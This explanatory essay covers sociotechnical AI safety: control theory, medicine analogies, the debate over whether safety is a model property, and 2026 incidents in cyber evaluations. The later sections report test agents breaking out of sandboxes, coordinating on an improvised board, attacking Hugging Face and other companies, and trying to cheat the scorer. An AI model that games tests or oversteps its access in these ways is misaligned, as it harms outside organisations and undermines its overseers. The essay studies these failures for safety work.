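# Sociotechnical safety for AI: laws, user education, platform policy and access controls

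## What sociotechnical safety means

Sociotechnical safety is an approach to preventing harm from technology that considers the people, organisations and rules around a machine as well as the machine itself. It developed in industries such as aviation and energy, where accidents can happen even when every part works as specified. The term is fairly new in AI. NIST, the US standards agency, described AI systems as "inherently socio-technical in nature" in its 2023 risk management framework. That November, a workshop at Stanford University brought together researchers on AI safety and researchers on fairness and accountability. Valenzuela and Harding (2024) report in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* that the philosopher Seth Lazar argued there that a goal such as "safety" needs both deep technical work and an equally good understanding of incentives and power.

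The approach leads to four kinds of measures: laws, user education, platform policy and access controls. Medicines have long had all four, so they are a convenient first example.

### A tablet and the people around it

A laboratory can establish that each painkiller tablet holds the stated dose, but it cannot establish from the tablet alone that the medicine is safe. Safety also depends on whether the label gives the right limits for use, whether the prescriber knows about the patient's weak heart, whether the pharmacist hands over the right box, and whether the regulator hears of side effects that the trials missed. The tablet is part of a sociotechnical system, which consists of a technology and the people, organisations and rules that make, run, use and oversee it. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, similarly defines an AI system as technical artefacts, human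 agents and institutions.

Safety is then a system property, meaning that it belongs to the whole system and can't be determined from one part alone. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer whose work most of this field builds on, contrasts it with reliability in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). An engineer can test a valve on its own to learn how dependably it meets its specification, but can't tell whether it is safe without knowing the plant around it. Similarly, two tablets from the same batch are equally reliable, but one may help a patient while the other harms a patient already taking a drug that interacts badly with it. AI researchers disagree about whether a model is like the valve in this respect or can have some safety of its own.

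### Safety as control

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. The controller may be a person, a piece of software, a company or a government agency, and it needs four things:

- a goal, which for safety means a limit that the process must stay within;
- some means of acting on the process;
- feedback about the state the process is in;
- a model, meaning a working picture of the process and of how it will respond.

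The limit on a doctor who prescribes the painkiller is that the drug's risks must not outweigh its benefits for the patient. The doctor acts by writing the prescription, gets feedback when the patient describes how the week went, and relies on an understanding of the drug from its label, journals and the manufacturer's sales staff.

Accidents follow when one of the four fails. If the label is wrong, the doctor works to the wrong limit. If a patient buys the same tablets elsewhere, the doctor cannot act. If the patient never mentions a side effect, the doctor gets no feedback about it. And a doctor who believes the drug is milder than it is will prescribe it too freely, even if the rest of the consultation is careful. Leveson stresses this last kind of failure, in which the controller's understanding does not match the facts. The controller may then omit a necessary action, take a harmful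 one, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late. Accidents can also happen when the instructions are sound but nobody follows them.

Leveson uses "control" in a broader, less authoritarian sense than the word suggests, including physical design, professional custom and even self-interest. She distinguishes passive controls, which protect just by being present, from active ones, which need someone or something to notice a danger, interpret it and respond before the harm is done. A child-resistant cap is passive, while a pharmacist's check for clashing prescriptions is active and so can fail at more points. Most of the measures people propose for AI are active.

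In *Applying System Engineering to Pharmaceutical Safety*, Leveson, Couturier and colleagues applied the model to Vioxx, a pain reliever that its manufacturer withdrew years after launch following many reports of harm. They listed the safety goals of the American medicines system, checked whether someone was responsible for each, and found no obvious gaps. The problems they identified were in how the responsibilities interacted. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the manufacturers and the doctors were all responsible for watching for side effects, which works if they share what they know but fails if each relies on the others. Companies were legally required to report all the side effects they learned of, which gave them a reason to avoid running studies that might find some. The FDA office that reviewed new drugs got a significant part of its budget from fees that the companies paid.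 Delay made all of this worse, because doctors had written millions of prescriptions by the time anyone acknowledged the first severe side effects.

This explanation comes from models that experts from industry, medicine and the FDA reviewed. Leveson and colleagues could not test the models as a whole against data because much of the data was proprietary or did not exist.

The same four conditions also apply to software. Dobbe applies them to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities using a risk-classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. In his reading, all four were deficient. Officials acted on illegitimate inputs, the system did not represent how a false accusation affects a household, and no safeguard limited the damage.

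### The control structure around a chatbot

A control structure is the chain of bodies that set limits on a process and receive reports on whether the limits hold. For a drug, the doctor controls the patient's access, the FDA controls what the manufacturer may sell, and Congress has some control over the FDA through its budget. In Leveson's diagram of a regulated American industry, laws, standards and penalties pass down the chain, and accident reports, audits and whistleblowers' accounts pass back up.

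Suppose a pharmacy chain offers its customers a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. At the top of the structure, a legislature passes a statute and decides which agency will enforce it and with how much money. The developer, the company that trained the model, is below the agency. It turns the statute into procedures for its staff and writes a usage policy, which states what the model may be used for. The pharmacy chain is the developer's business customer. Its software uses the model through an API, an interface to the model on the developer's servers, and the chain adds its own instructions, such as referring questions about overdoses to a human pharmacist. At the bottom, the user types a question and decides what to do with the answer.

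Reports should travel the other way. The user complains to the pharmacy, the pharmacy tells the developer about a run of bad answers, the developer reports a serious incident to the agency, and the agency explains its own actions to the legislature. Each has different information. The developer can look for patterns across thousands of customers but may not know who the users are, while the pharmacy may know the user's name and prescriptions but not how the developer trained the model. Neither knows whether the user took the tablets. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it outside the developer's control, the developer can no longer see how people use it or cut off their access.

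Time lags affect this structure, as they did the one around Vioxx. Leveson notes that standards can take years to write or change, and that where technology moves quickly, lower levels may have to adapt or add to the controls from above. In AI, this means developers write many of the rules themselves. Her model allows this, because it requires only that someone suitable carry each responsibility, not that government regulate. She would prefer company management to carry it, since management directly controls design and operations, but government has to step in where companies are unwilling or unable.

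Control structures also decay. Dobbe cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who found that defences tend to degenerate when pressure to cut costs dominates. A structure that worked at first therefore needs continued monitoring.

### Four kinds of measure

The four kinds of measure act at different places in the structure and on different people.

| Measure | Whose conduct it targets | For a medicine | For a chatbot |
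|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Mainly companies that make or supply the product | The manufacturer's duty to report side effects | A developer's duty to report serious incidents |
| User education | Users, and staff who work with the product | The pharmacist's advice on when to take the tablets | Training in the kinds of mistake the chatbot makes |
| Platform policy | Customers and users of one provider | A pharmacy chain's own limit on sales per person | A usage policy that forbids certain uses |
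| Access controls | People who might misuse the product, or use it without the necessary skill | Prescription-only status | An identity check before a customer gets a risky capability |

A law binds every company within its jurisdiction. A platform policy is a private condition of service that covers only the provider's own business, and the provider can change it at short notice. User education leaves the choice with the user, so it can help people who mean well but is of little use against those who don't. Access controls also work on people who don't intend to comply, because they remove the opportunity for misuse, but they require honest users to prove that they qualify for access too.

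Training and identity checks can both be safety measures. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies Leveson's hazard analysis to products built on machine learning, counts training, human oversight and government regulation among the controllers. Leveson's definition of a loss, in her slides for *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, includes deliberate harm as well as accidents, so the same analysis covers both forged and misread prescriptions.

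### Rules, checks and consequences

Any of the four measures can consist of only a rule, so it helps to distinguish between the rule, a check that people follow it, and a consequence if they do not.

With medicines, the rule might be that a manufacturer must report side effects to the FDA. The check might be an inspector comparing the company's internal files with the reports it sent in. The consequence might be a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of permission to sell. The three correspond roughly to Leveson's conditions, with the rule as the goal, the check as feedback and the consequence as a means of acting. A regulator without a check does not know whether anyone complies, and it can do little about violations it finds if there is no consequence.

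A check can also mislead if it measures only a proxy for what matters. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators ordered a valve to move and their instruments wrongly indicated that it had, because the designers had wired the signal to register only that the valve had power. Similarly, a regulator who confirms that a company has filed a safety plan has direct evidence that the plan exists, but only indirect evidence of what the company's staff do.

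Consequences can be large even when they come late. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Still feeling the Vioxx pain*, Vioxx brought its maker some $11bn in revenue and reportedly cost it nearly $6bn in litigation, including a $950m settlement with the US government in 2011. Revenue is not profit, so these figures do not show whether the company made money on the drug. The litigation came long after patients had taken the tablets. It could compensate some of them and may have deterred other companies, but it could not prevent the harm those patients had already suffered, as an earlier check might have.

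### Two criticisms

People who doubt sociotechnical measures usually make one of two complaints, and often run them together.

One is that the measures are process-heavy. This can mean that they are too burdensome. Marc Deluca and Jeff Fetterman write that the burden of risk-management programmes for medicines complicates the work of healthcare providers and can get in the way of patients who need the drug. "Process-heavy" can also mean that the process achieves nothing. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) criticises "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals" in AI, meaning audits and documentation of models that people carry out without asking how they lead to safer outcomes. The paper recommends several organisational measures, but objects to activity that has lost its connection with the hazard. The extreme case is paper compliance, where a company produces the documents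 a rule requires without reducing the harm the rule is aimed at.

De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied a Dutch city's public register of the algorithms it uses. They cite earlier research that called such registers a "meaningful box-ticking exercise", because filling one in makes an organisation take stock of its systems and their risks. Their own workshops, in which eight participants examined a single welfare tool, also identified hazards that the register alone would not have revealed, such as citizens being unable to contest a wrong decision. This suggests the register was of some use to the people who filled it in, but less useful to the people it was meant to protect.

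The other complaint is that the measures are weakly enforced, meaning that compliance is poorly checked or violations have too little consequence, whatever the merits of the rule. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used companies' published safety frameworks and enacted law to describe a generic developer of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time). They then looked for who was responsible for carrying out each control. For four controls, including the authority to pause or restrict a system and the reporting of incidents, they found nobody named in public documents. They note that companies may have such people and not disclose them. The finding therefore doesn't prove that enforcement is weak, but if outsiders can't tell who is responsible, they would find weak enforcement hard to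 notice.

The two complaints, that a measure is burdensome and that it is poorly enforced, can apply separately. Suppose a pharmacist must complete a long form and wait for approval before dispensing a certain drug, and the computer will not release the order until the approval arrives. That rule is burdensome but thoroughly enforced. Now suppose doctors must report suspected side effects on a form that takes five minutes, but nobody checks for missing reports. That rule is light, but a busy doctor can ignore it. Cutting paperwork might improve the first rule but would not help the second, which needs somebody to look for missing reports and some reason for doctors to care. When a measure has both faults, the remedies conflict. An agency that responds to poor compliance by demanding more reports adds to the burden, and it does not improve enforcement unless it has staff to read them.

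## The argument that a model cannot be made safe on its own

Before releasing a model, developers train it to refuse dangerous requests. They also employ people to attack it and report which attacks succeed, a practice called red teaming. The main argument for laws, user education, platform policies and access controls is that this work cannot make a model safe for everyone to use. If it could, those other measures would matter much less.

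In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask whether a model is safe without describing the setting it will work in. Their main example is an email.

### Marketing or fraud

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a short, friendly email congratulating an office manager on her firm's move to a new building, mentioning that a discount on desks ends on Friday, and asking her to click the link below. A furniture shop could send this email to win a customer, but a fraudster could send the same words with a link to a page that steals her password. In their own small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that models write persuasive emails of this sort, tailored to one person from public information. They point out that the malicious part is the web page or attachment, not the text, and the fraudster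 has no reason to show that part to the model.

Their reasoning has five steps, although they don't number them:

1. Whether an output does harm depends on who uses it and for what.
2. The model often cannot tell who that is or what they intend.
3. A safeguard inside the model must therefore refuse some legitimate users or serve some harmful ones.
4. Other parts of the system have the missing information.
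5. Safety work therefore belongs in those parts too.

In the email case, the model can't solve the problem by reading more carefully. It could ask what the email is for, but a fraudster would claim to sell desks. If the two requests are word for word the same, a model that refuses half of them stops half the fraudsters and turns away half the shops. Usually there are some clues that let a safeguard do better than chance. But most people who want help with an email are honest, so even a good safeguard refuses many of them by mistake. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a fraudster, and the safeguard refuses 90% of fraudsters and 1% of everyone else. Out of 100,000 requests, it stops 90 fraudsters, lets 10 through and refuses 999 honest users, about 11 for every fraudster it stops.

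Better clues are available outside the model. The office manager's mail scanner can check the link against a list of known fraudulent addresses. Her colleagues know whether the firm buys from that shop. The developer can see from the whole account that one user has requested 300 such emails in the names of 40 companies. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is much easier to review an account afterwards than to judge one request at a time, because the reviewer has more information and an actual attack can serve as evidence of intent. They would put the main defences against phishing where the emails arrive, in scanners and blocklists, which have existed for a couple of decades and work fairly well.

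They find the same pattern in other kinds of misuse. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about synthetic biology in general, so a model that could never help one would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading slant afterwards. A model also has no way to determine whether an essay question is homework.

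More recently, reporters for Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* tested half a dozen major chatbots and found that anyone could still easily use them to plan and carry out a persuasive scam. This is good evidence that safeguards inside models can fail, but weaker evidence for the argument about context. The reporters were testing for failures of safety training, which developers can hope to fix. Better training would not catch Narayanan and Kapoor's harder case, an email that breaks no rule.

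An email scanner has more information than the model that wrote the email, but it still has to decide which messages to flag, and it can still make mistakes. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) examines whether language models can detect sophisticated phishing while raising few false alarms. A filter that raises many would hide real offers and invoices from the people waiting for them.

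### Other routes to the same conclusion

Other writers base their case less on missing information. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* eight months before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, Lazar and Nelson (2023) called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate and argued that only a sociotechnical approach could truly limit the dangers of advanced AI. They noted that major companies were reportedly investing in AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) summarises the questions they thought technical work could not answer: what accountability society needs from AI companies, and how to govern a technology that could transform society. A developer could train a model to meet its own specification perfectly without answering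 either question or settling who should have written the specification.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) criticizes the International AI Safety Report, a January 2025 survey by 96 experts. The report's glossary defines a system as one or more models combined with components such as interfaces and content filters, which leaves out the user. It defines safety mainly as the avoidance of harmful outputs. Dobbe objects that the technical methods in the survey address reliability, which Leveson distinguishes from safety. A facial recognition system can be accurate and still cause harm when someone uses it to single out a minority. Weather models sometimes give airlines wrong forecasts, but flights stay safe because crews get live measurements and train for sudden changes.

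On this view, engineers should set safety goals for the whole system and then work out what the model has to do. Dobbe goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. Using a model for more purposes puts it in more complex settings, each with its own hazards, and nobody fully understands how such models work inside. He suggests that a simpler model may be the more logical choice for many safety-critical uses.

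Part of this dispute is about what "safe" means. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes that researchers have reached no consensus on what counts as AI safety work. If a safe model is one that causes no harm in use, then by definition no model can be safe alone, but one could be, at least in principle, if safety only means never producing certain outputs or taking certain actions. Dobbe's usage has a long record in engineering, but a developer who adopts it still doesn't know how to divide a budget between training the model and monitoring customers.

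### Past disasters

Kroll and colleagues draw six lessons from accidents and argue that the AI industry has not learned them. Their title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, replacing speed with AUC, a common measure of how well a model sorts cases into two classes.

| Lesson | A past case | The same fault in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Engineers warned about launching the shuttle Challenger in the cold, but the warnings did not decide the matter | Developers treat benchmark scores as safety |
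| Incentives work against safety | Business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on the 737 MAX | Companies reward releases, and safety reviewers have no veto |
| Permanent rush uses up safety margins | The US Navy cut safety-critical work from the submarine Scorpion's overhaul, and later lost the vessel | Companies see themselves in a race and ship early versions |
| Nobody wants bad news | Silicon Valley Bank's own test showed that rising interest rates could hurt it, and the bank changed the test's assumptions | Findings about harm go through lawyers and press officers |
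| Safe components do not make a safe system | At Chernobyl, investigators found no specific component failure | Developers rely on filters and certificates in place of oversight |
| Blame passes to the operator | An Uber test car killed a cyclist in 2018, and prosecutors charged the safety driver | Providers put a human "in the loop" and disclaim later harms |

A developer that cites a model's benchmark scores as evidence that it is safe in a hospital makes the same mistake Boeing made with the 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's successful use in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for putting it in the airliner. The subsystem differed in important ways in the airliner, and nobody told the pilots. Fatal crashes followed, and regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year.

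These cases show that disasters can happen even when the components are good. They are weaker evidence of how much it is worth improving components, because Kroll and colleagues chose them as illustrations and did not count the accidents that better components have prevented. Technical faults also played a large part in several of the cases. The Challenger's rubber seal failed in the cold, and Uber's software did not recognise the cyclist. Even for Chernobyl, the paper mentions design flaws that the Soviet nuclear industry ignored. A better seal and a better reactor would have been worth having. Kroll and colleagues call good results on model tests necessary and say they do not dismiss technical work.

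The history of car safety is also a warning for people who favour sociotechnical measures. The car industry's slogan was "engineering, education and enforcement", and by engineering it meant road design. None of these measures changed the car, so they let manufacturers treat crashes as somebody else's responsibility. Nader brought the car itself back into the discussion. An AI developer could similarly use its usage policy and its advice to users as a reason not to make its product safer.

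### O'Keefe's reply

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) thinks Narayanan and Kapoor make several important points and some incorrect ones. He argues that safety is sometimes a model property, in the sense that it sometimes makes sense to intervene at the model level, while other measures belong in the surrounding system or the setting of use. Choosing where to intervene takes skill, and he finds blanket statements against either approach unhelpful.

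O'Keefe's reply uses "model property" in a different sense from Narayanan and Kapoor. They ask what safety depends on, while he asks where work on safety is most useful. Both views can be right. Whether a valve is safe depends on the plant, but the plant's owner may still do best to buy a better valve. O'Keefe's practical question still challenges the later steps of the argument.

One claim in this argument is that the model often can't tell who is asking or why, but how much it can tell is partly a design choice. A pharmacy can tell its chatbot that its users are customers, not doctors, and a developer can vet certain users and give them a more permissive model, as trusted-access programmes do. Users also reveal a lot over a long conversation. Once the system passes this information to the model, the model can act on it, as can other parts of the system.

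The claim that a safeguard must refuse some legitimate users or serve some harmful ones is true, but it is true of pharmacists and mail scanners as well. A model also has options between full help and refusal, such as a general answer without the operational details, which spreads the error more thinly without removing it. What matters is the cost of each mistake, and a little arithmetic helps here. Let *p* be the share of requests that would lead to harm, *H* the extra harm from serving one of them, and *B* the benefit of serving a legitimate one. Serving everybody does harm of *pH* per request on average, and refusing everybody loses a benefit of (1 − *p*)*B*. Refusal is the better policy when

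*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*.

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, refusing every request makes sense only if the harm from that one is more than 999 times the average benefit of each of the others. For emails it almost certainly isn't, since a fraudster can write one without the model, and the calculation includes only the harm the model adds.

The best example against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument comes from their own essay. They first listed sexual images made without a person's consent as an exception to their rule. A reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person consented, so the case fits the rule, and they corrected the essay. They still call a blanket refusal to generate nudes a worthwhile tradeoff, because refusing honest users does far less harm there than it does with emails. This supports O'Keefe, because it shows that building a safeguard into the model can be right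 even when the model lacks the context and the safeguard refuses legitimate users.

Whoever has the missing information may also not act on it. A large employer may have a good mail scanner and staff to run it, while a pensioner at home may have neither. Daniel Frank, a retired accountant, clicked on a link in an AI-generated email during a Reuters simulation. With an open-weight model, the developer has no accounts to review. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that defences outside the model place a heavy burden on the rest of society. They also wrote in 2024 that nobody had reliable evidence of how well developers' monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little.

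O'Keefe can accept that safety work also belongs in other parts of the system, but disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger claim in the essay that defences against misuse must "primarily" be outside models.

### A request that is harmful in nearly any hands

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that sexual images of children, unlike the emails, are harmful however they are used, and that developers should train models to refuse to make them. The first step of the argument fails here because the user's identity and purpose make no difference. The model can refuse without more context, and nobody with a legitimate need is turned away.

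A request for complete instructions for making a pathogen spread more easily is nearly as clear. A few researchers might have a legitimate use for them, but a developer can give them access through a vetted route. The possible harm, *H* in the arithmetic above, is so large that even a small share of harmful requests justifies refusal. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about biology concerned the general questions around such a project, and it is much less convincing for a request that combines them all. They also argued that the hard parts were obtaining materials and growing cells in a laboratory, which the information already available online did not solve. That was a judgement about the models of March 2024. They advised using red teaming as an early warning of what new models let attackers do, so they expected such judgements to need revision.

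Even refusal training depends on the system around the model. Someone has to decide which requests the model should refuse. A patient user can split a forbidden request into twenty ordinary ones, and a reviewer who sees the whole account is more likely than the model to notice. If the model is open-weight, a user can retrain it to remove the refusals. Refusal training still seems worthwhile, because it stops direct requests with almost no effect on other users and forces an attacker to take a slower and more visible route.

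### An agent that does harm nobody asked for

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to pursue a task over many steps. Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce its storage bill, and the agent deletes the only backups. Or suppose an engineer asks an agent to finish a test, and it finds a password and breaks into another firm's server to get the answers. Neither case involves a fraudster, and the user, the developer and the victim would all have refused to allow what the agent did. The second case resembles the 2026 test breaches, described in the next section, in which agents attacked outside organisations.

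Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about misuse by people, and said their argument applied less strongly to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Each step of the argument looks different when it is applied to agents.

When a model acts as an agent, harm still depends on context, but the user's intention is no longer the important part. The same command can be harmless on a simulated server and a crime on a real one, and the agent may lack the information to tell which one it is using. Otherwise, it often has more information than anyone else, because it has read the files and written the commands. This applies even to phishing. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* defines a fully automated campaign as one in which the model gathers the information, writes the email, delivers it and adapts as it goes. A model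 that does all of this has much more context than one asked only to write an innocent paragraph.

The choice between refusing honest users and serving dishonest ones also mostly disappears, because no honest user is let down when an agent declines to break into a stranger's server. An agent so cautious that it stops to ask about every file would be somewhat less useful, but that is a much smaller problem than refusing to write emails.

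People outside the model may know less than it does and work far more slowly. David Krueger's talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* presents this difference in speed as a problem for keeping a human in the loop, because a machine can take its next step in milliseconds while an organisation may need weeks to discuss results and decide. A reviewer who reads the logs on Monday can explain what happened at the weekend, but it is too late to prevent it.

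The case for outside measures still stands, but for different reasons. In the email example, the mail scanner is useful because it has information that the model lacks. In the agent example, a restricted network connection is useful because it applies whatever the agent has concluded, rightly or wrongly. An agent without permission to delete backups cannot delete them, whatever its reasons. Such limits are useful because they don't depend on the part that failed. If engineers set them up carelessly, only the model's training is left as protection.

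A mathematical result suggests why better training alone may not be enough for agents either. Valenzuela and Harding describe a proof by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell about a person who cares about several things but can give an optimiser only some of them as its target. Under mild assumptions, the optimiser eventually reaches states that are arbitrarily bad for that person, because it sacrifices whatever the target omits to gain more of what the target includes. In the storage example, the target is the bill and the omitted item is the ability to recover from a fire. Hadfield-Menell extended the argument to groups and argued that people whose concerns the target leaves out end up worse off, which is a reason to consult them. Some of his audience doubted that the formal details carry over to real systems, and the proof treats the things people care about as independent, which they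 often aren't.

Agents are also a difficult case for Kroll and colleagues, who reject questions of risk "from AI" itself, especially where these distract from how components interact in real systems. An agent that breaks into a server is a component in a real system, but its own conduct is part of what went wrong. Their method can handle this if the analyst examines the agent, the open network connection and the missing supervisor together, and keeps the agent's behaviour on the list of hazards. Dobbe offers a better starting point because he argues that once developers know about a malfunction, it becomes foreseeable, and they, not the user, are responsible for preventing the harm.

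### Insufficient or misdirected

The weak claim in this debate is that work on the model is insufficient, and the strong claim is that this work is misdirected and the effort should go elsewhere.

The five steps support the weak claim well for misuse that resembles the email, and many people on both sides already accept that claim. Narayanan and Kapoor say that red teaming and training are not useless. According to Data & Society, the US National AI Advisory Committee, which heard some of these ideas from Narayanan, found that AI safety requires both technical and sociotechnical approaches. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) proposes research that would extend existing AI safety work, and some of its authors do that work themselves. Even Lazar and Nelson, who use the word "inadequate", are making the weak claim.

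Dobbe comes closest to making the strong claim, at least for general-purpose models in safety-critical settings. That claim follows from the five steps only if an extra hour spent on the model prevents less harm than an extra hour spent on filters, monitoring or law, and none of these writers measures whether it does.

Krueger suggests that work on the model might even increase the danger if it only partly succeeds. He calls this the "ditch of danger". A company has little reason to deploy a badly aligned system, one that does not do what its makers want, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes profitable before it becomes trustworthy, and the company releases it while others bear much of the risk. This is a thought experiment about incentives, though, and it is a stronger argument against releasing partly aligned systems than against finishing the work of aligning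 them.

The missing premise is probably true for marketing emails, where the model has almost no information to judge by and the scanner can check the link. It is probably false for the agent, because harm begins with the model's choice of action, which training can address directly. To test the premise, a researcher would need to compare how fraud or unauthorised actions changed after a developer altered only the model and after it altered only the monitoring. Developers hold most of the records needed for that comparison.

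## The 2026 test breaches and the organisations behind them

Before releasing a model, developers measure how well it can break into computer systems. They usually switch off the safeguards in customers' versions, because they learn little about a model's abilities if it refuses to attack anything. Safety then depends on the test environment, which normally has no internet connection. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged that models under test had broken into the systems of outside organisations. Most of these breaches happened in environments built by a single contractor, Irregular. The largest happened in OpenAI's own environment, after weeks of warnings.

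### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two of its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit weaknesses in software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and the other was an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

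The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff of METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's own technical report, published the same day in August, describes them as looking for solutions online, while METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

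The test was also partly broken. It included 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, which made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task.

OpenAI's report gives most of the dates:

| Date (2026) | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training runs left each other messages on a shared internal service and reached the internet | An internal team noticed both |
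| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that they did not need to stop it |
| 4–5 July | The shared service failed, and staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and restarted cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | The tests continued |
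| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents | OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, although OpenAI had noticed its agents misbehaving well before then. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and Hugging Face confirmed that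 it had already replaced two of them. The attack was attributed nine days after the break-in began and publicly disclosed a day later.

By then the agents had run code on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Philipp Dubach, who summarises Hugging Face's timeline on his blog, added up its daily totals and got 17,613 actions.

METR's report is much better evidence about the agents than about OpenAI as an organisation. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 transcripts, largely with the help of AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies and the earlier incidents in training. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without an explicit note. The account of who saw which alert, and what they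 decided, therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

### An open connection at a contractor

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations from environments that Irregular provided:

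- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry, and 15 outside systems ran it in about an hour.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

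Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests that day. It told Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. It later found a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed.

Other customers of Irregular had the same problem. OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that its models had also exploited a real website during one of Irregular's tests. Meta made a similar announcement a day later, and the blogger Simon Willison (2026) quotes its spokesperson blaming "a misconfiguration by Irregular", which had given a Meta model internet access. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May during another Irregular test, according to a report that Willison also quotes. The Hugging Face intrusion did not involve Irregular's environment, although ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular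 the source of ‘misconfigurations’* claimed in August that all the incidents revealed so far did. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) correctly explains that the agent in the Hugging Face case exploited a previously unknown flaw, while Meta's and Anthropic's models had a connection that someone had left open.

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with its contractor, Irregular. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, and says neither company knew this was false. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular says it unintentionally made internet access available, and that its background check on the fictional company's name missed the real web address. It also argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. A firm that runs both connected and isolated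 tests has to record which is which, and Irregular now plans a clearer process for agreeing with customers on each test's setup.

Anthropic says that both companies could have checked the connections beforehand or reviewed the logs more thoroughly. Neither company names anyone whose job was to confirm that the environment was closed. Anthropic says it will approach the repairs as if it were responsible. That is sensible, but it doesn't establish who was responsible in January or April.

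Irregular's account also has gaps. It traces the problem to a single test scenario, but Anthropic's July disclosure alone describes three. The Record quotes a professor, Woodward, who objected to Irregular's statement that it had no evidence that customers' systems had been breached. The statement concerned the AI companies, not the organisations that their models had attacked, and he thought its placement could mislead readers.

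### Limits, alerts and the power to stop

Each of Leveson's four conditions for control (a limit, an accurate picture, feedback and a means of acting) was weak in at least one of these cases.

OpenAI set the limits on its own test. In the contractor's tests, Irregular built the environment and Anthropic described it to the model in the prompt. Irregular says the instructions in the scenario with the matching name included the target's addresses inside the simulated network. But according to Anthropic, none of its prompts specified which systems were in or out of scope. The statement "You have no internet access" described the environment, but it turned out to be false and gave the model no rule about what to do on the internet.

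Several people wrongly believed that the environment was closed. At Irregular and Anthropic, apparently nobody knew otherwise. At OpenAI, some staff had seen agents use the message board and reach the internet in late May, and responders encountered the board again on 27 June. But OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board, or understand the significance of the agents' messages, when they dealt with the failure in early July. They fixed the damaged service and restarted the tests, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

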